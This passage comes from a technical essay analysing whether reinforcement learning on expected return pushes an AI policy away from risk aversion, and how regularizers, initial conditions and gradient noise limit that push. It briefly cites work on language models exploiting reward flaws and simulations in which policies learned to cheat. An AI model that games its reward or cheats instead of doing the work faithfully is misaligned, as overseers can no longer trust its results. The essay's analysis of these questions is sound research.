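| Curvature h | Chosen displacement | Average return lost | Gradient there | Gradient at a displacement of 0.1 | Time to halve the displacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.005 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 6.9 |
| 0.01 | 10 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.001 | 69 |

A flat peak in average return therefore does not weaken the training pressure on an agent that has chosen its own best trade-off between return and risk. The agent gives up more average return than it would near a sharp peak. But its policy also starts further from the peak, so it keeps a larger fraction of its caution after a training run of fixed length.

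The earlier example with sure offers between $0 and $100 has exactly this shape. The average payoff is highest at a threshold of $50, and h is 0.01. The risk-averse threshold of $37.99 is $12.01 away, which gives the earlier slope of 0.12 and loss of 72 cents. After 69 units of training time, the threshold is about $44 and the loss is 18 cents. The loss decays twice as fast as the distance from $50 because it depends on the square of that distance.

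Flatness weakens the push if something else fixes the displacement. For example, a developer might instil a certain amount of caution in other tasks, so that the policy has the same displacement at every peak. A limit on how cautious the policy can be has a similar effect. If the displacement δ cannot exceed D and the agent would otherwise choose a larger one, the gradient at its chosen point is hD, which shrinks to zero as the peak flattens. In the extreme case, an exact tie, h is zero.

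Training speed also depends on how the parameters represent the policy. If the policy is parameterised by 10δ instead of δ, the gradient for the same behaviour is a tenth as large, and caution decays a hundred times more slowly. The average return lost is the same, because it depends only on behaviour.

Real return surfaces can be much less regular than this. *Fractal Landscapes in Policy Optimization* (2023) shows that the return can be so jagged that no direction improves it at some points, even in a deterministic environment. According to *Identifying Policy Gradient Subspaces* (2024), other researchers found that when they changed a policy's parameters along its gradient, the average return rose for small steps and then dropped sharply, which did not seem to happen in random directions. The quadratic formula is therefore at best a guide to small changes around a smooth peak.

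### Flat returns and robustness

Some researchers look for flat peaks because they expect policies there to cope better with disturbances. In *Flat Reward in Policy Parameter Space Implies Robust Reinforcement Learning*, Lee and Yoon (2025) argue that if slightly changing a network's parameters has little effect on its average return, then slightly changing its actions also has little effect. In their simulations, flatter policies also coped better with changes to the environment's dynamics and reward function.

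*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) adapts this result to language models that exploit flaws in their reward. Its proof assumes that actions follow a normal distribution with a fixed spread and that the reward changes smoothly with the action. These assumptions poorly describe an all-or-nothing choice between gambles. *Flat-RLVR* (2026) applies a training method that seeks flat regions of parameter space to language models, and reports that the method reduces their tendency to concentrate on a few responses. Entropy bonuses may also flatten the surface. *Evidence on the Regularisation Properties of Maximum-Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) cites experiments in which they smoothed it and reduced the number of local optima.

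Robustness of this kind differs from risk aversion because it concerns how much the average return changes when the parameters or surroundings change, not how widely outcomes are spread. When the choice is between a sure $50 and a half chance of $100, every policy averages $50, so the average return is as flat around the policy that always gambles as around the one that never does.

Seeking flatness could still favor caution in some tasks. Near a cliff, a small change to the parameters may cause a fatal step, so the return is probably more sensitive to such changes on the edge route than on the detour. It is unclear whether developers would accept a lower return in exchange for flatness. *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* (2025) finds that high returns and resistance to deliberate attacks conflict in practice, although they can coincide in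 theory. That finding is about how policies behave under attack, not about flatness in their parameters.

### Local optima

A cautious policy could also survive because every small change makes it worse. Maddison, Lawson and colleagues (2017), in *Particle Value Functions*, give a simple example of such a trap. An agent acts twice, each time either staying in its current state or leaving it. It cannot tell its two possible states apart, so it stays with the same probability p both times. Its average return is

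J(p) = 1.5p² − 2p + 1.

Always leaving earns 1 and always staying earns 0.5. Between them, the average return is lowest at p = 2/3, where p is the probability of staying and the return is about 0.33. The slope is 3p − 2, so gradient ascent from any p above 2/3 leads to always staying, the worse of the two policies.

This trap has nothing to do with caution, but a similar one can protect it. Imagine that an AI chooses a bold or a cautious method at each of two stages, and can neither tell the stages apart nor remember its first choice. Two bold choices give it a half chance of $100, two cautious ones give it a sure $40, and one of each gives it nothing. If it is bold with probability p at each stage, its average payoff is

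J(p) = 50p² + 40(1 − p)²,

which is lowest at p = 4/9. An AI that starts out bold 30% of the time will become entirely cautious under expected-return training, although it could earn $10 more on average by being entirely bold. One that starts out bold half the time will become entirely bold. If the AI could remember its first choice, it could learn to follow a bold start with a bold finish, and the trap would disappear.

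Developers have strong reasons to remove such traps, because they also limit performance. Maddison and colleagues found that making the objective more risk-seeking in their two-state example widened the range of starting points that led to the better policy, until it covered every value of p. In a cliff-walking task, none of their runs with the ordinary expected-return objective reached the goal, even with 64 simulated agents at a time. Policies trained with more risk-seeking objectives explored more widely and eventually solved the task. A developer who adopted a risk-seeking objective to improve performance would also be training the policy directly against caution.

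Changing the starting point can also help, but not reliably. *Completion vs Optimality* (2026) describes a simulated bricklayer who has to balance effort against accumulating damage. With the usual starting point, two of ten training runs escaped a poor strategy. When the researchers started the policy near the best level of effort, four escaped and the other six fell back within the first 10,000 updates. The researchers had decided in advance that six escapes would confirm their explanation and three or fewer would refute it, so the result was inconclusive.

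A policy that seems trapped may only be learning slowly. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) reviews many proofs that policy-gradient methods eventually reach the best policy under various conditions, even though the return surface is not concave. But softmax training can stay near a worse policy for a very long time. The delay is longer when the best action starts with a lower probability or has a smaller advantage in average reward. In the choice between the $40 and the gamble, for example, a policy that rarely gambles changes slowly but is not trapped. When training relies on sampled actions, however, updates that are too aggressive can trap the policy. *Small steps no more* notes that some faster variants of policy gradient can commit to one action forever before they have tried the others enough.

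Larger networks can also appear to settle and then change abruptly. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026) studies regret, the gap between a policy's average return and the best available. Its theory relates regret to a geometric measure of complexity, which is low where many nearby parameter settings perform almost equally well. The theory predicts that training will move from simple policies with high regret to complex ones with low regret.

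In one experiment, an agent searched a grid for cheese, which was in the top-left corner in about a third of episodes and anywhere on the grid in the rest. The agent first moved up and left with equal probability, then learned to head reliably for the top-left region, and finally went straight to the cheese wherever it was. Between these stages, regret dropped sharply as the policy became more complex. A simple cautious policy might likewise last for much of a training run and then give way quickly, so a long stable period would not show that the caution was permanent.

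## Regularization that cancels, limits or only delays the push

Regularization adds a term to the training objective, usually to stop a policy from changing too much or settling too early. If the expected return slopes towards gambling, such a term might still hold a cautious policy in place. Call the term K(θ), so that training now climbs J(θ) + K(θ). The term removes the push only if the total gradient at the risk-averse policy is zero,

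∇J(θ) + ∇K(θ) = 0,

and that policy is a stable maximum, meaning that training brings the policy back after a small disturbance. If the risk-averse policy never gambles at all, the condition is easier to meet: the total slope only has to be negative, so that any gambling lowers the objective.

### Penalties on spread

The most direct remedy is to penalize risk itself, for example by maximizing the average return minus λ/2 times its variance. In the running example, a policy that gambles with probability p averages 40 + 10p dollars. The variance of its payoff is

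2,500p + 100p(1 − p) = 2,600p − 100p².

The gamble's own variance contributes 2,500p. The rest comes from randomizing between two options whose averages differ by $10. At p = 0, the slope of the penalized objective is therefore

10 − (λ/2) × 2,600 = 10 − 1,300λ,

which is negative if λ is above about 0.0077. At λ = 0.01, which corresponds to the usual α, the slope is −3, and a policy that never gambles is a stable maximum.

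Near the break-even value, the outcome depends on where the policy starts. The slope at other values of p is 10 − 1,300λ + 100λp, which rises as gambling becomes more common. When λ is between 0.0077 and 0.0083, never gambling and always gambling are both stable. At λ = 0.0078, for example, training makes a policy gamble less if it starts out gambling less than 18% of the time, and more if it starts above that.

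In the earlier investment example, the best stake is again 1.25/λ, so the penalty keeps it at the risk-averse agent's choice of 0.5 only if λ is exactly 2.5. The stake would rise to 0.625 if λ were 2 and fall to 0.25 if λ were 5.

A variance penalty also gives wrong answers when the stakes are large, as Pratt's approximation does. At λ = 0.01, a free 50% chance of $1,000 scores 500 − 1,250 = −750 and declining it scores zero, so training would teach the policy to decline.

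Luo and colleagues compared nine penalties on spread and found that those based on variance made policy updates unstable. The Gini deviation, which is half the average absolute difference between two independent returns, performed more consistently. In the running example it rises by 50 per unit of p at p = 0, so a weight above 0.2 keeps the policy cautious. But the break-even weight is the same at any scale, because dividing all the payoffs by ten divides both the average gain and the Gini deviation by ten. So the policy would also take a sure $4 over a half chance of $10, although a CARA agent with α = 0.01 would gamble. A policy trained with a variance penalty of λ = 0.01 would make the same choice as the CARA agent.

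### The entropic-risk gradient

The objective that Nass and colleagues used, the certainty equivalent of the return, avoids both mistakes. Its gradient has the same form as the ordinary policy gradient, but a different weight multiplies each episode's log-probability gradient. With the average return as a baseline, the ordinary weight is R − E[R]. The entropic weight can be written as

(1/α) × [1 − exp(−α(R − C))],

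where C is the certainty equivalent of the current policy's return. As α shrinks to zero, this weight approaches R − E[R]. The table shows the weights for a policy that almost never gambles, so that both E[R] and C are about $40.

| Result | Ordinary weight | Entropic weight, α = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Gamble pays $100 | 60 | 45.1 |
| Gamble pays nothing | −40 | −49.2 |
| Average for the gamble | 10 | −2.0 |

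The entropic weight shrinks wins and magnifies losses enough to reverse the push. A win's weight can't exceed 1/α, which is 100 here, while a loss's weight has no limit. Unlike the variance penalty, this objective pushes the policy toward caution from every starting point, because expected CARA utility is linear in p.

In a small test problem, Nass and colleagues found that the method's risk-averse updates always reduced the variation in the policy's exploration, and they warn that the policy may therefore settle too early.

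### A KL penalty toward a cautious policy

Developers of language models often use a different penalty, β times the KL divergence between the policy and a reference policy. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that, without this penalty, the policy may exploit errors in a learned reward model. The reference is often the model after supervised fine-tuning. If that model is risk-averse, the penalty might seem to preserve its caution.

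Let q be the reference policy's probability of gambling, and let z and z_ref be the log-odds of gambling under the current policy and the reference. The divergence is

KL = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)),

and its derivative with respect to p is z − z_ref. If gambling raises the average score by Δ, the slope of the penalized objective is

Δ − β(z − z_ref).

At the reference policy, z equals z_ref and the penalty has no slope. The first training step is therefore exactly what it would have been without the penalty. As the policy moves away, the penalty pushes back harder, until the slope reaches zero at

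z = z_ref + Δ/β.

This point is stable because the slope is positive below it and negative above it. The penalty therefore limits the final shift in log-odds to the difference in means divided by the penalty weight.

Suppose the reference policy gambles 2% of the time and the score is one point per $100, so the gamble's $10 advantage is worth 0.1 points.

| Penalty weight β | Final shift in log-odds | Final probability of gambling |
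|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.022 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.05 |
| 0.03 | 3.3 | 0.36 |
| 0.01 | 10 | 0.998 |

The same result holds for any number of options. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) shows that the best policy under a KL penalty gives each response a probability proportional to its reference probability times exp(reward/β). *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces this formula to earlier work in control theory and says that language model researchers largely rediscovered it.

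*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that the regularized optimum gives every action a positive probability if the reference does, and concludes that the penalty prevents collapse onto a few actions. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (Huang, Xu and Li, 2026) proves that a fixed penalty can leave nearly all the probability on one strategy if the best strategy's reward advantage is large enough relative to β. Both results are correct, because a positive probability can be very small. In the last row of the table, the policy still takes the sure $40 about once in 450 choices, which is too rare to call the policy cautious.

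The penalty also doesn't account for risk. The shift depends on the difference in average payoff but not on the gamble's spread, so replacing the half chance of $100 with a sure $50 would produce the same shift. When the stakes are ten times larger, with a sure $400 against a half chance of $1,000, Δ is 1 point, and a weight of 0.1 lets the probability of gambling rise from 2% to 99.8%. A CARA agent with α = 0.01 would be far more opposed to this gamble than to the smaller one, but the penalty does far less to keep the policy from taking it.

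A developer could compensate by choosing a reference that is more cautious than the policy they want. With β = 0.1, a reference that gambles 0.75% of the time would produce a stable policy that gambles 2% of the time in the original example. But the extra caution needed depends on Δ, so a single reference would need a different margin in each task. And if the developer trains the model to be cautious but keeps its earlier, bolder version as the reference, the penalty pulls the policy back towards gambling.

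Dhoot and colleagues avoided this problem when they trained models to imitate a risk-averse teacher. Their loss was only a KL divergence from student to teacher, so no task reward pushed the models away from caution. Adding a task reward would have had the same effect as raising the teacher's log-odds of gambling by Δ/β.

Some algorithms that limit the KL divergence even push policies toward risk. Relative entropy policy search limits how far each update can move the policy, and it weights each sampled return R by exp(R/η), where η is positive. Nass and colleagues show that this weighting makes it risk-seeking. If η is $100, a 50% chance of $100 has an average weight of 1.86, against 1.65 for a sure $50, although both average $50. The formula for the regularized optimum has no such bias when it uses each choice's average reward.

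### Kinked penalties and hard limits

The KL penalty fails to stop the first step because it is smooth and has its minimum at the reference policy, where its slope must be zero. A penalty with a kink there can hold the policy exactly. Suppose the penalty is c × |p − q|. Any increase in gambling costs c per unit of p and gains Δ, so the policy stays at q if c is greater than Δ. With many parameters and a penalty of c times the distance from the risk-averse policy θ_A, the condition is

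‖∇J(θ_A)‖ < c.

If c is too small, the penalty may not limit gambling at all. In the two-option task, the gain and the penalty both grow linearly as the policy gambles more often, so if the gain is larger at first, it stays larger until the policy always gambles.

A method called Occupancy-Regularized Policy Optimization, or ORPO, uses a kinked penalty to discourage policies from exploiting a flawed score. It penalizes the square root of the chi-squared divergence, a measure of how differently two policies behave. In the two-option task, the penalty is

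strength × |p − q| / √(q(1 − q)).

The denominator is small when gambling is rare, so a given increase in gambling incurs a larger penalty. With q = 0.02 and Δ = 0.1, any penalty strength above 0.014 keeps the policy unchanged.

*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) gives the strength that ORPO's theory recommends as the score's standard deviation under the reference policy times √(1 − r²), where r is the correlation between the score and the true objective. If each choice's average payoff counts as its score, the standard deviation here is also 0.014, so the recommended strength is too low to hold the policy in place whenever r is above zero. If r is 0.6, the penalty cancels 80% of the push, and the remaining 20% still leads to constant gambling. This follows from ORPO's purpose, which is to let a policy improve its score when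 the score is informative.

A hard limit works however strong the push is. If the developer caps gambling at 2% of the time, the policy will stay at 2%. A limit on divergence is looser. With q = 0.02, a KL limit of 0.01 would let the policy gamble about 4.3% of the time, and training would raise it to that rate. A variance limit can work well when the policy chooses how much risk to take. In the investment example, a limit of 0.01 holds the stake at exactly 0.5.

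### Entropy bonuses

An entropy bonus rewards varied choices. It is equivalent to a KL penalty toward a reference that chooses every option equally often, so the log-odds of gambling settle at Δ/τ, where τ is the weight of the bonus. With Δ = 0.1, the policy gambles 73% of the time at a weight of 0.1 and 52% at a weight of 1, and no positive weight brings gambling below 50%.

When a policy is already cautious, the entropy bonus strengthens the push towards gambling. At p = 0.02 and τ = 0.1, it raises the slope towards gambling from 0.1 to 0.49, because gambling more often also makes the policy's choices more varied. The bonus can indirectly favour caution where random moves are dangerous, as on the cliff edge, but in a choice between two gambles it favours randomness.

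In *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026) propose dividing each outcome's reward by its probability to keep choices varied. This leads a simple softmax policy to choose outcomes in proportion to their rewards. If we treat the two choices in the running example as outcomes worth $50 and $40, the policy would gamble 56% of the time. The method prevents collapse onto gambling, but it is no more sensitive to risk than an entropy bonus.

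Risk measures and entropy bonuses can work together because the risk measure determines which actions are preferable, while the entropy bonus discourages the policy from becoming almost deterministic too early. Yu and Ying (2023), in *On the Global Convergence of Risk-Averse Natural Policy Gradient Methods*, add an entropy bonus to an objective that combines the average cost at each step with the average of the worst costs, and prove that their method converges to the best policy for the combined objective.

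### Mixing in cautious choices

Developers can also oppose the push with training data. Suppose a fraction f of the training tasks are capability tasks, in which gambling earns Δ_c more on average. In the rest, gambling loses Δ_r, because the reward favours the risk-averse choice. If a single tendency to gamble governs both, the gradients balance when

f × Δ_c = (1 − f) × Δ_r.

With Δ_c = 0.1 and Δ_r = 1, this happens when ten tasks in eleven are capability tasks, as in the earlier example.

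However, exact balance fails the stability test. The gradient is then zero at every probability of gambling, so sampling noise can move the policy. A slight excess of capability tasks would eventually make it gamble all the time. The developer should therefore include more cautious tasks than balance requires.

Imitation behaves differently. Suppose the developer trains the model to copy cautious choices, and let w be the weight of this training. Copying a cautious choice changes the log-odds of gambling in proportion to −wp, so the total gradient is

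p(1 − p)Δ − wp = p × [(1 − p)Δ − w].

If w is at least Δ, the policy becomes fully cautious. Otherwise its probability of gambling settles at 1 − w/Δ, which is 10% if w = 0.09 and Δ = 0.1. This mixture is stable because imitation pulls harder relative to reward as gambling becomes more common. A small error in the proportions then changes the final policy only moderately.

All of this, like combining Resource Lottery Training with ordinary capability training, assumes that the model treats the two kinds of task alike. Existing experiments do not settle whether it would. Zhang and colleagues trained a model on worked examples at low stakes, which raised the rate at which it chose the safe option at astronomically high stakes from 2% to about 70%, but they did not also train it on a return that rewarded gambling.

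### Early stopping and moving references

Stopping training early leaves the gradient unchanged and only limits how long it acts. With Δ = 0.1 and no penalty, an exact gradient takes about 330 units of training time to raise the probability of gambling from 2% to 5.3%, the same level that training with a KL penalty of β = 0.1 approaches in the long run. If training continues without the penalty, the probability reaches 50% at about 570 units and 98% at about 1,140.

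A short run can therefore preserve most of a policy's caution, but any later training resumes the push away from it. The usual rule of stopping when performance stops improving does not help, because by then the policy has learned to collect the extra return from gambling.

A KL penalty also provides no lasting limit if the developer periodically replaces the reference with the current policy, because each replacement allows another shift of Δ/β. With β = 0.1 and a starting probability of 2%, a policy that converges at each stage gambles 5% of the time after the first stage, 13% after the second, 29% after the third and 53% after the fourth.

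Sinha and colleagues argue that common remedies for collapse, including KL constraints between successive policies, only delay it. They write that the KL penalty "merely opposes this pressure" and needs careful tuning. Their argument fits a reference that moves during training well, but their theorem covers training on expected return alone, and a penalty with a fixed reference changes where training ends. With β = 0.1, the policy in the table stays at 5% however long training lasts. Experiments on language models by Huang and colleagues give a practical reason not to rely on this, since accuracy eventually fell sharply both with and without a KL penalty. They attribute the fall to the loss of alternative ways of solving problems, though they did not study caution.

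### Robustness to errors and aversion to risk

Regularized policies have a reputation for robustness, which sounds close to risk aversion. Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, show precisely what the robustness consists of. Maximizing a KL-penalized return is equivalent to playing against an imagined adversary who lowers the rewards of some actions and may raise others. If d(a) is the amount by which the adversary lowers the reward of action a, its choices must satisfy

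Σ π_ref(a) × exp(d(a)/β) ≤ 1,

and its most damaging choice is

d(a) = β × ln(π(a)/π_ref(a)).

The adversary therefore lowers the reward of any action that the policy takes more often than the reference does. In the table's β = 0.1 row, it lowers the gamble's average from 0.5 points to 0.403 and raises the sure amount's from 0.4 to 0.403. The agent is then indifferent between them, so it has no reason to change its policy further. For every change to the rewards that the constraint allows, the policy's average return under the modified rewards is at least as high as its penalized return under the original ones.

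This guarantee protects against errors in the score. The adversary changes the average reward of each action, so it does not distinguish a gamble from a sure amount with the same average.

Later results extend this link but still concern uncertainty about rewards. *Twice Regularized Markov Decision Processes* (2023) proves that planning for the worst reward function in a given set is equivalent to adding a penalty whose form depends on the set. *Discrete Compositional Generation via General Soft Operators and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows how to construct the matching set of rewards from the penalty, for a broad class of convex penalties. *Behavior-Discriminative Reward Shaping for Reward-Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that researchers have extended such results to penalties on which states a policy visits, and that these penalties can protect against errors that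 affect many neighbouring states together.

Liu and colleagues consider an adversary who can choose any true reward function with a given correlation to the score. They prove a lower bound on how much a policy improves the true average reward over the reference policy. In their experiments, their method achieved better worst-case rewards than ORPO, and its results varied less as the correlation changed. That variation is across possible reward functions and doesn't measure how widely outcomes vary when the reward function is fixed.

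The adversary has to change the probabilities of rewards to produce risk aversion. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) considers an adversary that can do this but incurs a penalty proportional to the KL divergence from the original probabilities. The worst case is exactly the entropic risk measure. For the half chance of $100, with a penalty of $100 per unit of divergence, the adversary cuts the probability of winning from 50% to 26.9%. This lowers the average payoff to $26.89, and adding the penalty of about $11.10 gives $37.99, the certainty equivalent at α = 0.01.

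The same divergence therefore makes a policy cautious about gambles when it measures changes to the odds, but keeps the policy close to a reference when it measures changes to the policy itself. *A Unifying Lens* notes that the two penalty weights have distinct roles, although it sets them equal for simplicity. *Policy Regularized Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes with Linear Function Approximation* (2025) also separates the two uses, adding a penalty for departing from a reference policy to a method that already optimizes for the worst changes in how the environment responds.

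### Whether a risk penalty concedes the argument

A defender of the pessimistic argument can object that it concerns training on expected return, and that adding a risk penalty, such as subtracting the variance, changes the objective. On this view, the need for a penalty confirms that expected-return training gradually removes risk aversion.

The objection is right that a risk penalty makes the fourth premise false, because the penalty cancels the push, and that this doesn't make the argument invalid. But changing the objective and changing the reward are less distinct than the objection suggests. *Risk-averse policy optimization via risk-neutral policy optimization* (Bisi, Santambrogio and colleagues, 2022) shows how to turn several risk-averse objectives into ordinary expected-value problems, which any standard algorithm can solve.

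For the variance penalty, their method amounts to scoring each episode as

R − (λ/2)(R − η)²,

where η is the policy's current average return. If λ = 0.01 and the policy almost never gambles, η is about 40. A win then scores 82 and a loss scores −8, so the gamble averages 37, against 40 for the sure amount. The algorithm still maximizes an average, and the average now favours caution. Because η changes as the policy learns, Bisi and colleagues alternate between updating η and updating the policy. They also let the agent see how much it has already earned, since the best choice may depend on the running total.

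The gradient of the entropic objective points in the same direction as the gradient of expected CARA utility. A developer could therefore get the same effect without a moving η by scoring the final return on a fixed curve, as in the earlier example with bank balances.

Only the objection's point about incentives still holds. When a risk penalty works, a developer who judges the model by its original average score loses the mean gap, which is $10 per choice in the running example. KL penalties are easier to accept because developers already use them for other reasons, but they only limit the push. If developers compete on average score, they have a reason to weaken a risk penalty until it no longer keeps the policy risk-averse.

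## How strong the push is and how far it reaches

Even where no penalty cancels the push towards gambling, training may end before the push changes the policy much. The policy may rarely gamble, luck makes the gradient estimates noisy, and most tasks may not involve risk at all. People who agree that the gradient points towards gambling can therefore still disagree about whether it would change an AI much.

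### Slow starts

In the choice between two options, the log-odds of gambling change at the rate

dz/dt = Δ × p(1 − p),

where Δ is the difference in average score and t is the learning rate times the number of steps. Dividing by p(1 − p) and integrating from the starting value z₀ to even odds gives the time until the policy gambles half the time:

t = [exp(−z₀) − exp(z₀) − 2z₀] / Δ.

The term exp(−z₀) is the initial odds against gambling, and it dominates when gambling is rare. The time is then roughly 1/(Δp₀), where p₀ is the starting probability of gambling. The table uses Δ = 0.1. Its last column is for natural-gradient updates instead.

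| Starting probability of gambling | Time to reach 50%, ordinary gradient | Time to reach 50%, natural gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 133 | 22 |
| 2% | 568 | 39 |
| 0.1% | 10,100 | 69 |
| 0.01% | 100,200 | 92 |

Progress is slow at first because the policy learns about the gamble only in episodes when it gambles. If it starts out gambling 0.1% of the time, it needs about 9,600 units of training time to reach 2%. Halfway through the time it takes to reach 50%, it still gambles only 0.2% of the time. A developer who tested it then would see almost no change, although the policy would later shift quickly to gambling most of the time.

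The push is even weaker when a bold choice helps only alongside other good choices. *LongRLVR* (2026) derives the same p(1 − p) formula for a model that selects passages from a long document before answering a question. It also shows that the gradient for selecting a necessary passage shrinks as the model becomes less likely to have selected enough of the others for that passage to help. Similarly, a risky investment might be worth 0.1 points more than a safe one only when the AI runs the rest of the business well. If the AI does so 5% of the time, the average advantage is 0.005 points and learning takes 20 times as long.

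As in the earlier near-tie, a third, worse option can make a cautious policy more cautious for a while. Mei and Osband (2026) call this self-trapping in *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape*. Suppose the policy almost always takes the sure $40 but occasionally gambles or takes a sure $20. By their condition, gambling becomes more likely relative to taking the sure $40 only if the policy gambles more often than it takes the $20.

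The delay can be long even in a tiny problem. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* describes a choice between rewards of 1, 0.9 and 0.1, in which the policy starts with a 94% probability of choosing the worst. If the best option starts at 5% and the second-best at 1%, the policy is close to optimal after 100 iterations. If those two probabilities are swapped, the policy first moves towards the second-best option and takes more than 7,000 iterations to move away from it. *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge* (2021) constructs a chain of states in which such delays compound, because the best action in a later state keeps getting less likely until the policy has learned what to do in earlier states.

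Natural-gradient methods avoid most of this delay. They measure a step's size by how much it changes the policy's probabilities, which here means dividing the ordinary gradient by p(1 − p). The log-odds then change at the constant rate Δ, so the waiting time grows only with the logarithm of the initial odds. These are again the replicator dynamics from biology. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) proves that the natural policy gradient reaches the best policy, with a guarantee that has no factors for the problem's dimension.

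These results assume exact gradients. An algorithm that learns from samples still has to gamble before it can learn anything about gambling. If it gambles with probability p, a natural gradient weights each gamble by about 1/p to make up for its rarity. At p = 0.001, a single lucky or unlucky gamble therefore gets a weight of about 1,000.

Mei and Osband propose a different correction, which shrinks the influence of rare actions that do worse than average. It removes the trap that the sure $20 creates. It would hardly speed up a choice between only the $40 and the gamble, because that choice doesn't include the worse option, the $20.

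### Vanishing gradients in language models

Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023) prove a more general result in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*. For any prompt, the size of the expected gradient is at most a constant times the standard deviation of the reward to the power of two-thirds. The standard deviation is taken over the model's own responses to the prompt, and the constant depends on the network and the length of the response. If nearly all the responses earn the same reward, the gradient nearly vanishes, even if some other response would earn a much higher reward.

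In their model, the response alone determines the reward. A gamble's reward also depends on chance, so the relevant spread is the standard deviation of the two choices' average rewards, Δ√(p(1 − p)). With Δ = 0.1, this is 0.014 when the policy gambles 2% of the time and 0.003 when it gambles 0.1% of the time. Wins and losses make the observed rewards vary much more without strengthening the push, so a developer who monitored only the observed spread would overestimate the push's strength.

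Razin and colleagues looked for the problem in seven text-generation datasets and found many affected prompts in three of them. On one, NarrativeQA, reinforcement learning alone reached an average training reward of 0.10. Higher learning rates, more randomness in sampling and entropy bonuses did not improve on this, but supervised fine-tuning first raised the final reward to 0.54. In smaller experiments that used the exact gradient, reinforcement learning was still extremely slow on the affected inputs, so poor exploration was not the only cause.

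Razin and colleagues prove that, in a simplified linear model, reinforcement learning needs time at least proportional to 1/s², where s is the initial standard deviation of the reward, while supervised fine-tuning needs time at most proportional to ln(1/s). A little imitation can therefore remove the protection that a cautious policy gets from rarely gambling. If a developer trains a policy to copy examples of gambling, its log-odds of gambling rise at a rate of 1 − p, where p is its probability of gambling. Three units of this training raise p from 0.1% to 2%, which would take reinforcement learning about 9,600 units at the same learning rate. On NarrativeQA, Razin and colleagues used only 1% of the examples and 40% of the usual steps in the imitation phase, and reached 96% of the reward that followed a full phase.

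Research on GRPO, which compares responses within a group, has found the same weakness. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) shows that without division by the standard deviation, the gradient shrinks when nearly all or nearly none of a group's responses succeed. *EP-GRPO* (2026) examined 16,882 training steps from a run on mathematics problems with groups of eight. Groups with identical rewards, from which GRPO learns nothing, appeared in 59% of those steps, rising from 54% early in the run to 62% late. If a policy gambles 2% of the time, 85% of groups of eight would contain no gamble, and every response in them would earn the same $40.

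Dividing by the group's standard deviation partly offsets this for rare successes. *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) shows that each correct response gets more weight when the group contains fewer of them. One success among eight responses gets a weight of 2.65, while each of four successes gets 1. But *Learning Robust Reasoning through Guided Adversarial Self-Play* (2026) explains that updates based on so few successes are noisy. The larger weight helps even less with the half chance of $100. If it is the only gamble in a group of eight, it gets a weight of +2.65 when it wins and −2.65 when it loses, so its average weight is zero.

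Groups with identical rewards may also slow the drift in another way. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) studies training that reuses each batch of responses several times. Once groups with differing rewards have changed the shared policy, revisiting the identical-reward groups can pull it back towards the policy that produced the batch. GRPO did substantially worse without those groups. Groups of entirely cautious responses might help keep a policy risk-averse in this way, although the experiments did not involve risk.

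A real training run may also level off before the point that theory predicts. In *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training* (2026), researchers raised the reward for two kinds of formatting and trained language models for 400 steps with three KL penalty weights. The initial rate of change did not depend on the weight, which is consistent with a penalty that has no slope at the starting policy. The change then levelled off below the predicted equilibrium. Doubling the weight reduced the final shift by only about 27%, whereas theory predicts a reduction of half. The researchers conjecture that the optimization has an additional, implicit regularizer. In a separate test, they found evidence of one when they raised the reward but not when they lowered it, so developers can't count on it to protect caution in every case.

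### Noise

Chance can obscure the push in a short run. When a policy is equally likely to choose the $40 or the gamble, one episode contributes 2.5 to the gradient estimate on average, with a standard deviation of 17.7. As long as the policy changes little, the total push over n episodes grows in proportion to n, and the standard deviation of the noise grows in proportion to √n. The two are equal after (17.7/2.5)² ≈ 50 episodes.

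At that point there is about a 16% chance that the policy has moved towards caution. After 5,000 episodes, the accumulated push is ten times the size of the random part, so the policy is very unlikely to have moved that way. Noise therefore delays when the drift becomes visible, but does not stop it.

The less often the policy gambles, the longer the delay. The push grows as large as the noise after about 1,300 episodes if the policy gambles 2% of the time, and after about 26,000 if it gambles 0.1% of the time. Long responses also add noise. *The Optimal Token Baseline* (2026) explains that the gradient estimate sums a contribution from every token, or word fragment, in a response, so its variance grows with length, much as a random walk spreads out over time.

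Noise can also speed up the loss of caution in some runs. A few early wins make gambling more common, which gives the policy more chances to learn from it. Geodesic found this pattern in its simulations of faithful work and cheating. Some starting points led to faithful work with the exact gradient but to cheating in some runs with small samples, because the policy happened to try cheating early.

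### Small gambles and two kinds of risk aversion

The stakes also affect how many episodes it takes to detect the cost of caution. When the alternative is a sure amount, that cost is at most the gamble's risk premium. For a smooth utility function and a small gamble with standard deviation σ, Pratt's formula puts the premium at about ½λσ². The average of n plays has a standard error of σ/√n, which equals the premium when

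n = 4/(λ²σ²).

For λ = 0.01 per dollar, n is 16 plays at σ = $50 and 40,000 at σ = $1. These are minimums, since the agent often gives up less than the full premium. A trainer who wanted the premium to be twice the standard error would need four times as many plays. With Forethought's lower λ of 0.000001, even a 50% chance of $2,000 would take four million plays.

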